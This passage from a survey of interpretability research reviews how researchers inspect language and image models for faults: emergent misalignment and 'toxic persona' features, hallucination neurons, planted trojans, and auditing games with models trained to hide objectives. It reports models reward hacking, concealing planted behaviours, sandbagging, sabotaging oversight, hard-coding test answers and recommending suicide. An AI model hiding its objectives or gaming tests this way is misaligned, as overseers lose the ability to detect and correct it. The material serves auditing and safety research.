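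The 9.11 error has other possible causes. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to tokenization. A tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", so a model that compares the last tokens will treat 9.11 as larger. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, point to how models represent numbers internally. They asked Llama 3 8B to compare whole numbers below 1,000 that differ in a single digit. It was wrong in 6% of cases when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. A system that compared sizes should make the fewest errors when the hundreds differ, because those numbers are furthest apart. Each of these numbers is a single token for this model, so token splitting can't explain that pattern.

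These explanations are compatible. Tokenization may present the model with an 11 and an 8, and familiarity with verses and dates may make it more likely to rank them as whole numbers. If so, the Bible neurons are one influence among several, and switching them off could correct the answer without removing the underlying weakness.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, reports that the same error in the same model depends on the prompt's format. The model was wrong every time in one question-and-answer format, 95% of the time in its normal chat format, and never in a simpler format. If so, the two numbers and their associations with verses cannot be the whole cause, since all three formats used the same numbers. Sandoval then copied the output of the attention component in layer 10 from a run with a right answer into a run with a wrong one, which corrected the answer. Copying in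 the other direction caused the error. He also picked out eight neurons that were more active in the failing format, but steering them never corrected the answer.

But his evidence has serious weaknesses. He ran each prompt 1,000 times with randomness turned off, which is close to repeating one test. Of the five pairs of numbers he tried, only two produced the error in the failing format, and the repair worked for one. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which format fails, and it lists error rates such as 85% for models he ran only ten times, which is impossible. The eight neurons he failed to steer were not the ones Monitor had identified, so that failure doesn't count against Transluce's result. The dependence on format is worth checking again, but the proposed mechanism needs much better evidence.

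Models also make mistakes with numbers that don't look like verses or dates. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested whether models could pick the larger of two numbers written in different notations. Among open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, accuracy ranged from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 70%. Two older models nearly always picked whichever number came second. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors could recover information about the numbers' sizes. So at least part of the problem seems to be how a model uses information it already has, which a list of active neurons and their topics wouldn't reveal.

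### Bad advice and the "toxic persona" feature

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, to write insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers about unrelated subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for its cause inside the model.

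The researchers first showed that training on code wasn't necessary to cause broad misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, together with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each kind of answer and asked every copy 44 questions from outside its training. A grading model checked the replies for malicious intent and for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. One copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly.

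To find out what had changed, they used a method called model diffing. They took a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features, trained on the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer, and ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the 44 questions. For each feature they calculated

change = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

and they kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. A feature can become more active merely as a by-product of the training, so they then steered the original model with each of the 1,000. At every token, they replaced the layer's vector h with

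h′ = h + α · d

where d is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the push. A strong enough push in almost any direction makes a model talk nonsense, so they adjusted α to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%. They ended up with the ten features that had the strongest effect. Pushing GPT-4o along these directions made it misaligned, and pushing the fine-tuned copies the opposite way made them less so.

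The most effective of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and the change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the well-behaved ones. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that the model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen the characters likely to give it, such as villains and mockers, and bring out the rest of their behaviour too.

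The evidence that features were active and influenced behavior is much stronger here than in the 9.11 case, because it covers many fine-tuned copies and the steering works in both directions. But no single feature explains the fault. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did lead to factual errors. No feature produced quite the same pattern of misbehavior as any of the fine-tuned copies.

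Features that became less active matter too. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, repeated the procedure with the 1,000 features whose activations had fallen most. The largest fall was in a feature that is normally very active where the assistant's reply begins. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. However, steering the original model away from such features often did little to make it malicious. Training on bad advice therefore seems both to strengthen harmful characters and to weaken the normal assistant, and a developer who monitored only the toxic persona feature would miss the weakening.

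Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested the explanation on four models with public weights. They improved the comparison by fine-tuning one copy on harmful advice and another on good advice in the same field. Features that merely reflect more talk of medicine or law should rise in both copies and cancel out. From the 200 features with the largest increases in each field, they chose about 30 per model whose descriptions seemed relevant, such as manipulation or mockery. They then steered the well-behaved copies with each of these features, again allowing at most 10% incoherent answers.

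| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate of misaligned answers from steering | Rates from harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 25–35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 17–28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23–27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 21–27% |

The main result carries over to other models, although four in five of the chosen features failed to cause misalignment. The descriptions were still useful. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 features picked at random from the same lists of 200. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. Steering with a feature that changed in training is therefore not enough to make these models malicious.

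They also found that how much a feature increased during fine-tuning didn't predict how well the feature worked for steering. The method's initial ranking can therefore produce candidates, but it can't identify which of them matter.

A feature's ability to cause misalignment didn't predict its ability to remove it, either. The most harmful features in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair misaligned copies across the three fields. Steering can show that a direction can produce a behaviour, but the fine-tuned model may produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism. The 62% in Gemma 3 is well above what fine-tuning produced, so steering can't simply be reproducing what happened in training.

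Repairs are also hard to interpret, because several different ones work. In Gemma 2, suppressing a feature for megalomaniac declarations reduced misaligned answers to about 1%. In the copy trained on harmful medical advice, boosting a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced them from 27.5% to 1.25%. It is unlikely that both features caused the fault. A repair shows that a feature can counteract the misbehaviour, which is useful to a developer, but it doesn't establish where the misbehaviour came from.

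The villain explanation implies that the relevant characters come from the original training text. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains, accounts of domination and a lot of mockery. But when they fine-tuned models on such documents, even after turning them into questions and answers, the models mostly became incoherent, and at most 4.6% of their answers were misaligned. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with far fewer incoherent answers. Activating the right features is evidently not enough, because the form of the answers, or something about text written by a model, also matters. The persona explanation doesn't yet account for this.

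Some researchers already try to control model behavior through the features. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), for example, tries to prevent emergent misalignment by blocking selected SAE features during fine-tuning. This could help even if the features only partly cause the misalignment.

### Neurons that predict invented answers

Hallucination, in which a model gives a fluent answer with no basis in fact, occurs in ordinary models as released, whereas emergent misalignment appears after a model is trained on bad examples. Gao and colleagues had claimed that a tiny group of "H-neurons" can be used to detect hallucination and also helps cause it. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested this claim on two unmodified Google models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B.

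The researchers asked each question ten times. They labelled the question "faithful" if all ten answers were right and "hallucinated" if all ten were wrong, and left questions with mixed results out of the training data. They measured how much each of the model's 348,160 neurons contributed to its layer's output, then trained a classifier to predict the label from these measurements. The classifier had a penalty on the absolute values of its weights, like the one Wong and colleagues used on image networks, so nearly all its weights were zero. It kept between two and nine neurons, depending on the model and the questions.

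These few neurons predict hallucination surprisingly well. Given a random hallucinated case and a random faithful one, the classifier for Gemma scores the hallucinated one higher 97% of the time on biomedical questions, 81% on general trivia and 63% on questions from the web. Guessing would give 50% on each. Leaving out the borderline questions probably makes the task easier than it would be in everyday use, but the neurons' activity still clearly carries information about whether the model is about to be wrong.

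The evidence that they cause the errors is much weaker. Cavus and colleagues switched the neurons off, or doubled their activations, and measured the share of right answers:

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Neurons off | Neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

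The drops in the "neurons off" column are statistically significant, and the researchers take this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But if these neurons drove the model to invent answers, switching them off should make it more accurate. Instead accuracy fell slightly, and it also fell when the neurons were doubled. In Gemma, intervening on random neurons produced a drop more than half as large. The experiment supports only the conclusion that disturbing these neurons makes the model work a little worse. The original study had reported larger effects on behaviour, and Cavus and colleagues suggest that their stricter labels and the small number of neurons may explain the difference.

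They also tested whether other neurons would have served as well as the chosen ones. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier did not use. This can happen because of the penalty on the weights. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. The penalty is |1| + |0| = 1 if all the weight is on one neuron and |0.5| + |0.5| = 1 if it is split evenly. Including both neurons therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, and which one is selected is largely an accident. A penalty on squares would be 1² + 0² = 1 in the first case and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 in the second, so it favours splitting the weight.

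When they switched to a penalty on squared weights and selected the same number of top-ranked neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained, and none of it did for the web questions. The lists also changed when they retrained the classifier on different random samples of the same data. No neuron appeared on Gemma's lists for all three sets of questions. But a classifier trained on one set did better than chance on the others, so the sets share some signal, spread over more neurons than any of the lists contains.

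This matters a great deal for anyone who wants to repair the model by editing "the hallucination neurons", but it matters little for a monitor that warns users about doubtful answers, which can use any of several correlated neurons. Other researchers have looked for the cause of invented answers in circuits of connected features, which may be a better place to look than a short list of neurons.

### Faults that nobody had reported

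In all of these cases, people knew about the fault before anyone looked inside the model. Auditors also want to find unknown faults, and Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that model diffing can help. They repeated the first step of their method without the 44 test questions, comparing activations only on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activations had increased most, so an auditor could have come across them without knowing what to look for. The auditor would still have to recognise their importance. In the four models that Vetter and colleagues examined, most of the 200 top-ranked features were unrelated to harmful behaviour.

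Once researchers know which feature to watch, it can give an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misalignment showed up on the test questions only when at least 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active at 5% bad examples. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 test questions, but in other tests it was more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

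The researchers describe their case as fairly easy because the misbehaviour was obvious and simple to reproduce, and the fine-tuning was so brief that one SAE could describe the model both before and after it. Comparing models from different families is harder because their layers and activations don't correspond. For such comparisons, researchers can use a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one set of features from two models at once and can show which features belong mainly to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) proposes this as a way to look for unknown behaviours in new models, but only as a first step that other tests must follow. Developers have also begun to inspect the internals of their own unreleased models. Researchers report in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that written descriptions generated from the activations of Claude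 Opus 4.6 revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it.

Ordinary questions can also reveal unknown flaws. While preparing their experiments, Wang and colleagues put the 44 questions to an internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. The model sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who hadn't raised the subject. Nobody had known about this behaviour, which appeared in the model's answers before any comparison of its features.

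## Tests in which the flaw was planted

The GPT-4o version that recommended suicide may have had other faults that neither its features nor the test questions revealed, and nobody knows how many. When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they can count how often inspectors miss it. If four out of ten inspectors name the flaw, the inspection failed six times out of ten. The researchers can also give other inspectors a different tool, or no tool, and compare their success rates.

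Most of these comparisons are between black-box and white-box tools. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools, which include all the methods for inspecting units, also read or change the model's internals. If inspectors with a white-box tool find a planted flaw no more often than inspectors who only type questions to the model, the tool hasn't helped them, even if its output looks revealing.

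### Trojans in an image classifier

In 2023, interpretability tools still rarely uncovered bugs that nobody knew about. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, blamed this partly on the tools' dependence on existing data. Sorting photographs by a neuron's activation, for example, can't reveal that the neuron responds to smiley faces if no photograph contains one. They therefore concentrated on feature synthesis methods, such as feature visualisation, which construct an image from scratch.

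They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and planted 12 trojans in it by training it further on altered data:

| Type of trigger | Triggers and planted answers | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | smiley → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross; green star on a wallet → orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf → goose | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | jaguar → vizsla (a dog breed); elephant skin → ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler; wood grain on a ladle → capuchin monkey | 82–100% |
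| Object already in the photograph | fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → mobile phone; doughnut → spoonbill | 31–43% |

For the patch and style trojans, the researchers altered 1 in every 3,000 training pictures. Four of these triggers each work only on pictures of one class. For example, to teach the network that a green star matters only on a wallet, they also added the star to pictures of other things without changing their labels. For the object trojans, they changed no pixels and only relabelled some photographs that already contained a fork, an apple and so on. These trojans are the most like an ordinary spurious correlation. With all the trojans planted, accuracy on clean pictures had fallen by only 2.9 percentage points.

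Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods, which produce a heatmap of the pixels that influenced a network's answer. They made the task easy by using pictures that already contained a patch trigger, then measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's position. For comparison, they used a simple edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture and uses no information about the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. It covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes.

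The nine synthesis methods had a harder task because they received no pictures of the triggers. Four were versions of feature visualisation. Others optimised a patch to produce the planted answer, either pixel by pixel or by adjusting the internal numbers of an image generator to make the patch look more realistic. One of the two new methods, SNAFUE, starts with generated patches and searches a large collection of natural images for the ones that produce the most similar activations in the network.

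Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people to find out whether the resulting images helped people identify the triggers. Nine groups of 100 each saw the images from a different method, and a tenth group of 100 saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, people picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time. A score of 50% would mean that only about 43% of people had recognised the trigger, if the rest were guessing. No method worked for the style trojans. The group that saw all the images did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

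Casper and colleagues compared visualising the output neuron for the planted class with visualising ten neurons from the layer before it, and found the inner neurons less helpful. They say the likely reasons are that a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and that many of the ten neurons have nothing to do with the trigger.

The way they chose the ten neurons may also have contributed. They ran ordinary test photographs through the network, doubled each neuron's activation in turn, and kept the neurons that raised the planted class's score most on average. A neuron that responds to smileys is almost inactive on photographs without them, so doubling its activation changes little. The procedure would therefore tend to miss neurons that detect an unusual trigger. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger would have the same difficulty, because a neuron's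 usual importance is a poor guide to its role in a rare failure.

SNAFUE also bears on what Carter and colleagues suspected after their noodle and baseball attacks, that a more systematic search would find such patches better than a person reading an activation atlas. Casper and colleagues tested SNAFUE on all nine successful pasting attacks they knew of on ImageNet classifiers, including three from the activation atlas. It found natural patches that worked in every case, with no human involvement, and in most cases they resembled the originals. SNAFUE uses the network's internals, but it compares activations across a whole layer without interpreting individual neurons. A person is needed only at the end, to say what the successful patches have in common.

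### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

Researchers can also plant a spurious correlation just by choosing which examples to train on. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using short professional biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every training example right by detecting gender. To see which cue it had learned, the researchers tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

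The classifier was a simple linear one that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Marks and colleagues had already trained SAEs on the model's components. Their method, called SHIFT, ranks SAE features by their effect on the classifier, asks a person to judge which ones are irrelevant to the task, and then sets those features to zero. For a feature with strength f and a measure m of the classifier's performance, the effect is

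effect = m(with f set to 0) − m(unchanged)

Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effect from the rate at which m changes with f. When the relationship is curved, the rate at a single point can give a wrong estimate. Suppose m = f² and f = 3. Removing the feature sets f to 0 and changes m by −9, but the rate at f = 3 is 6, so the estimate is −18. The average rate between 3 and 0 is 3, which gives the correct −9. They approximated this average using the rates at ten points along the way.

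The ranking left 67 features. A person looked at the texts that most activated each one and the words it made more or less likely, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Many promoted words associated with women, for example. This table shows accuracy on the balanced test:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
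| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with the help of balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means it ignores gender. The original classifier was mostly detecting gender. Removing the features and then retraining on the same biased data made the classifier about as good as one trained on balanced data.

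Marks and colleagues also tried the method on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They then used balanced data, which the person judging features never had, to find and remove the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Even with this advantage, removing neurons worked much less well than removing features, so features were clearly the better unit to inspect in this model.

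It is less clear that the task required looking inside the model. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, argues that the task is too easy. Removing ten features from the very start of the model, where the representation of each token still mostly reflects that token alone, gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% in the worst group. The reply also describes a method that uses no features. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and then training a classifier on an early layer gave 93.7% accuracy on profession and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining.

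Deleting words works only if somebody already suspects gender. SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody knows the unwanted cue, and a person reading the 67 features would probably have noticed this one. But a simple count of the words most typical of each class would also have pointed to gender, with "he" and "she" near the top. A better test would use a cue that doesn't correspond to particular words, such as a reward model's preference for flattering answers over correct ones. The reply suggests this kind of test and says later studies of similar methods on harder data had promising results, though still in fairly artificial settings.

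### Language models with hidden behaviours

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a language model and others try to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues described one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, or exploiting weaknesses in the system that scores its answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 game, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

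The 2025 game showed that skilled people can uncover an objective that a model was trained to hide. But four teams and one model are too few to tell which tools helped the teams succeed, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Other researchers then replaced the teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the audit many times.

AuditBench extends this approach to 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B, a large chat model from Meta. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

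Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models described their behaviour when asked, which would make an audit too easy, so the researchers trained them not to. One version of this training used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The other, called KTO, also used revealing answers as examples of what to avoid, and produced models that were harder to audit. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of extra training gives the 56 models.

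The investigator was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set its instructions, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It then wrote ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

The black-box tools included prefilling, in which the agent writes the start of the model's reply; user sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message; and text completion, in which the model continues a plain text outside any chat. The agent often used these tools badly, so Sheshadri and colleagues also made "scaffolded" versions, in which a helper model writes a varied set of prompts and the agent receives all the results at once.

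There were five white-box tools. One listed the SAE features active on 50 general prompts. Another, the logit lens, converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. A third used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other two steered the model, one towards honesty and the other in a direction associated with admitting its behaviour.

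| Tool given to the agent in addition to chat | Type | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | black-box | 51.6% |
| None | black-box | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | white-box | 22.3% |

The agent did best with black-box tools. Activation oracles and steering towards admission were the best of the white-box tools, and each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

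These averages hide large differences between training methods. The next table shows how the five white-box tools, taken together, compared with plain chat:

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Extra training without revealing answers | Extra training with KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 6.7 points better | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | about the same | 3.8 points worse |

Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits of one kind of document-trained model and 82.6% of audits of the other, perhaps because these models learned their behaviour from plain text. No tool worked well on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. Nine of the 12 tools made the agent worse than plain chat, and none improved it by more than 2.1 points. A developer who tested a tool only on the easiest models would get a very misleading impression of it.

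SAE features helped the agent discover that one model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. On the document-trained version without KTO, the agent found this behaviour in 8 of 16 audits with an SAE, compared with 1 of 16 with plain chat. The SAE's output included features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent did better with tools that don't use features. It found the behaviour in 14 of 16 audits with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with either scaffolded text completion or scaffolded prefilling. For the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped. Scaffolded user sampling did, because the model often wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

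### Why useful evidence doesn't always help

Some tools in AuditBench produced good evidence, but the agent failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give several explanations. One is that the agent sometimes didn't use the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it.

A tool can also waste the agent's time. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Petri's summaries also took up time, and agents that read them questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with plain chat. The agent found a model's concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 audits with Petri, compared with 60 of 64 without Petri. Petri did help the agent find a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, which it found in 41 audits instead of 17.

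The hardest step is often turning evidence into the right guess. One model, when given an impossible programming problem, wrote code that returned the answers to the known tests and presented it as a full solution. The SAE showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent, or an experienced programmer, might have made the connection. The low scores therefore measure the tool and its user together, and are weaker evidence of how much information the features contain.

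A tool's design also matters a great deal. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced AuditBench's honesty steering with a version that derives its direction from different examples and applies it differently. On the document-trained models, audits with the new tool succeeded about 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 35% to 39% for the original tool and 42% to 44% without steering. The new tool's developers ran this test themselves, and it covered only the easier half of the benchmark. Still, the result puts a white-box tool roughly level with scaffolded text completion on those models. AuditBench's ranking therefore partly reflects how well each tool had been built by early 2026.

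### When a model's own explanation gives the answer away

White-box tools should be most useful when a model's own account of its behaviour is missing or false. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pando* that many comparisons don't control for whether the model gives a correct account. If it describes its rule correctly when asked, an inspector with a white-box tool may succeed only because the tool prompted a better question. The tool then gets credit for information that was available by questioning the model.

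The researchers therefore controlled what the models would say about themselves. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each case had ten fields. In one scenario, a model decided whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might use the level of oversight, whether logging was on, and the estimated risk. Some copies learned to give the true rule as their reason, others learned to give a false rule that used entirely different fields, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

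An inspector, also a language model, saw ten cases with the decisions of the model under test. In most conditions it also saw one other source of information, such as the model's explanation or a tool's output. The inspector inferred a rule, and another language model used the rule to predict the model's decisions in new cases. The share of correct predictions measured how well the inspector had understood the model.

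Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much any tool can add. Let D be the ten cases with their decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc is the highest accuracy that anyone could reach with the information in brackets, then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The quantity I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If I is 0.005, measured with natural logarithms, the right-hand side is √0.0025 = 0.05, so the tool can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. If the model's explanation already determines its decisions, I is zero and no tool can raise accuracy.

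The results fit this reasoning. When a model's explanation was truthful, reading it worked at least as well as any white-box tool. Gradient-based tools measure how much a small change to each field would change the decision, and they raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points when explanations were absent or false. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing, which follows connections between features, gave no reliable benefit.

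The researchers analysed what each tool's scores depend on and found a likely reason. Gradient scores mostly reflected which fields the model's decision depended on, while the other tools' scores mostly reflected which fields were in the text and their values. An SAE may correctly show that a case mentions low oversight, but the model represents that fact whether or not its rule uses it. Because a unit can be active without affecting the decision, the inspector has to choose among ten fields that all look equally present.

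### Planted biases in medical answers

The rules in *Pando* are artificial. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) instead planted biases that a medical model might pick up from real data. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to study. The paper's model organisms were copies of Llama 3.1 8B that tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or give low doses to Asian patients.

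They trained each copy on multiple-choice questions that rewarded the biased answer. They also included questions that left out the relevant detail about the patient and kept the original answer as the correct one, so that the model learned to respond to that detail and not just to prefer one kind of answer. The training covered only the choice of answer and left the model to produce its own reasoning, so the researchers could then test whether that reasoning mentioned the bias.

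An auditing agent first saw ten biased answers from the model. It then had 15 turns to ask questions and optionally use an interpretability tool before describing the bias. A language model rated each description from 1 to 5. The researchers ran three audits on each of 163 models and compared agents with and without white-box tools.

The race bias was the easiest to find, followed by gender and then age. All three white-box tools helped with race: honesty steering, SAE features with labels drawn from medical records, and the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that translates a layer's activations into words. In one race-biased model, the Jacobian lens showed the reference to an Asian patient and the words "minimal" and "minimizing", so it pointed to both the trigger and its effect. With the age bias, however, honesty steering lowered recovery by 0.21.

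That drop is small and doesn't necessarily mean that steering concealed the bias. Each tool use took up two of the agent's 15 turns, so an unhelpful tool left fewer turns for questions. The differences between biases are more informative. Models whose written reasoning openly mentioned the bias were much easier to audit with black-box access alone, with a correlation of 0.79. As in *Pando*, how much an inspector can learn without white-box tools depends heavily on what the model writes about its decisions.

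### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws could be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues point out that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than real debugging. Sheshadri and colleagues raise a similar concern about language models, citing work by Minder and colleagues which shows that training on a narrow subject changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. Inspectors may then recognise the subject of the training from the activations even when the model is processing unrelated text. A natural flaw that developed gradually over long and varied training might leave no such trace.

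If planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, a tool's failure to find them is more worrying. Zhong and colleagues argue from their own results that tools that do poorly on a simple rule in a small model are unlikely to do better in a real audit. But their argument assumes that planting never makes a flaw harder to find, and Wang, Bau and Wallace found signs that it can.

The researchers re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models that had not been trained to give explanations. These models followed their hidden rules, but their chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original's. The researchers then planted the same rules again with a gentler training method. The logit lens improved most in the models that recovered the most general ability. In a separate set of 19 models with harmless planted quirks,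 the logit lens also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A tool may therefore fail on a planted flaw partly because the planting damaged the model. But these are only correlations, and the clinical models didn't follow one pattern. The Jacobian lens revealed more in race-biased models with better medical accuracy, but less in gender-biased models with better chat quality.

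Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest a simple way to reduce the damage, which is to move the altered model part of the way back towards the original:

new weights = (1 − q) · original weights + q · altered weights

The value q sets the strength of the planted flaw, from 0 (absent) to 1 (full strength). In one age-biased model, lowering q to 0.8 did not weaken the bias, but below about 0.6 the bias became too weak for the test. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning moved back towards those of the original model.

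The most direct evidence comes from behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd responses from language models, mostly to real users' prompts, in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They used an AI agent to find the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of results from a line of code containing `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. It had evidently relied on the names and ignored the arithmetic.

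In these experiments, the correct answers are known even though no flaw was planted. Karvonen and colleagues showed another agent the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15 points. Some agents could also use activation oracles, SAE features or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests with planted flaws, but here none improved the predictions. The result held for two target models and for agents based on models from three companies, even after the researchers had an AI system spend a night optimising the use of each tool.

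The tools' output influenced the agents, but misleading cases offset the helpful ones. The output usually described both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. The language-based tool's output contained an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

This is serious evidence against assuming that success on planted flaws will carry over, but it doesn't isolate the effect of planting because the task also changed. In an auditing game the agent has to discover a hidden behaviour, whereas here it already knew the behaviour and had to judge its cause. A list of active features may help an agent decide where to look without showing what would happen after an edit. Karvonen and colleagues also ruled out steering and other interventions, since an agent that could intervene might just run the experiment. Their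 result therefore doesn't apply to steering tests such as the one that confirmed the toxic persona feature.

### What inspectors know in advance

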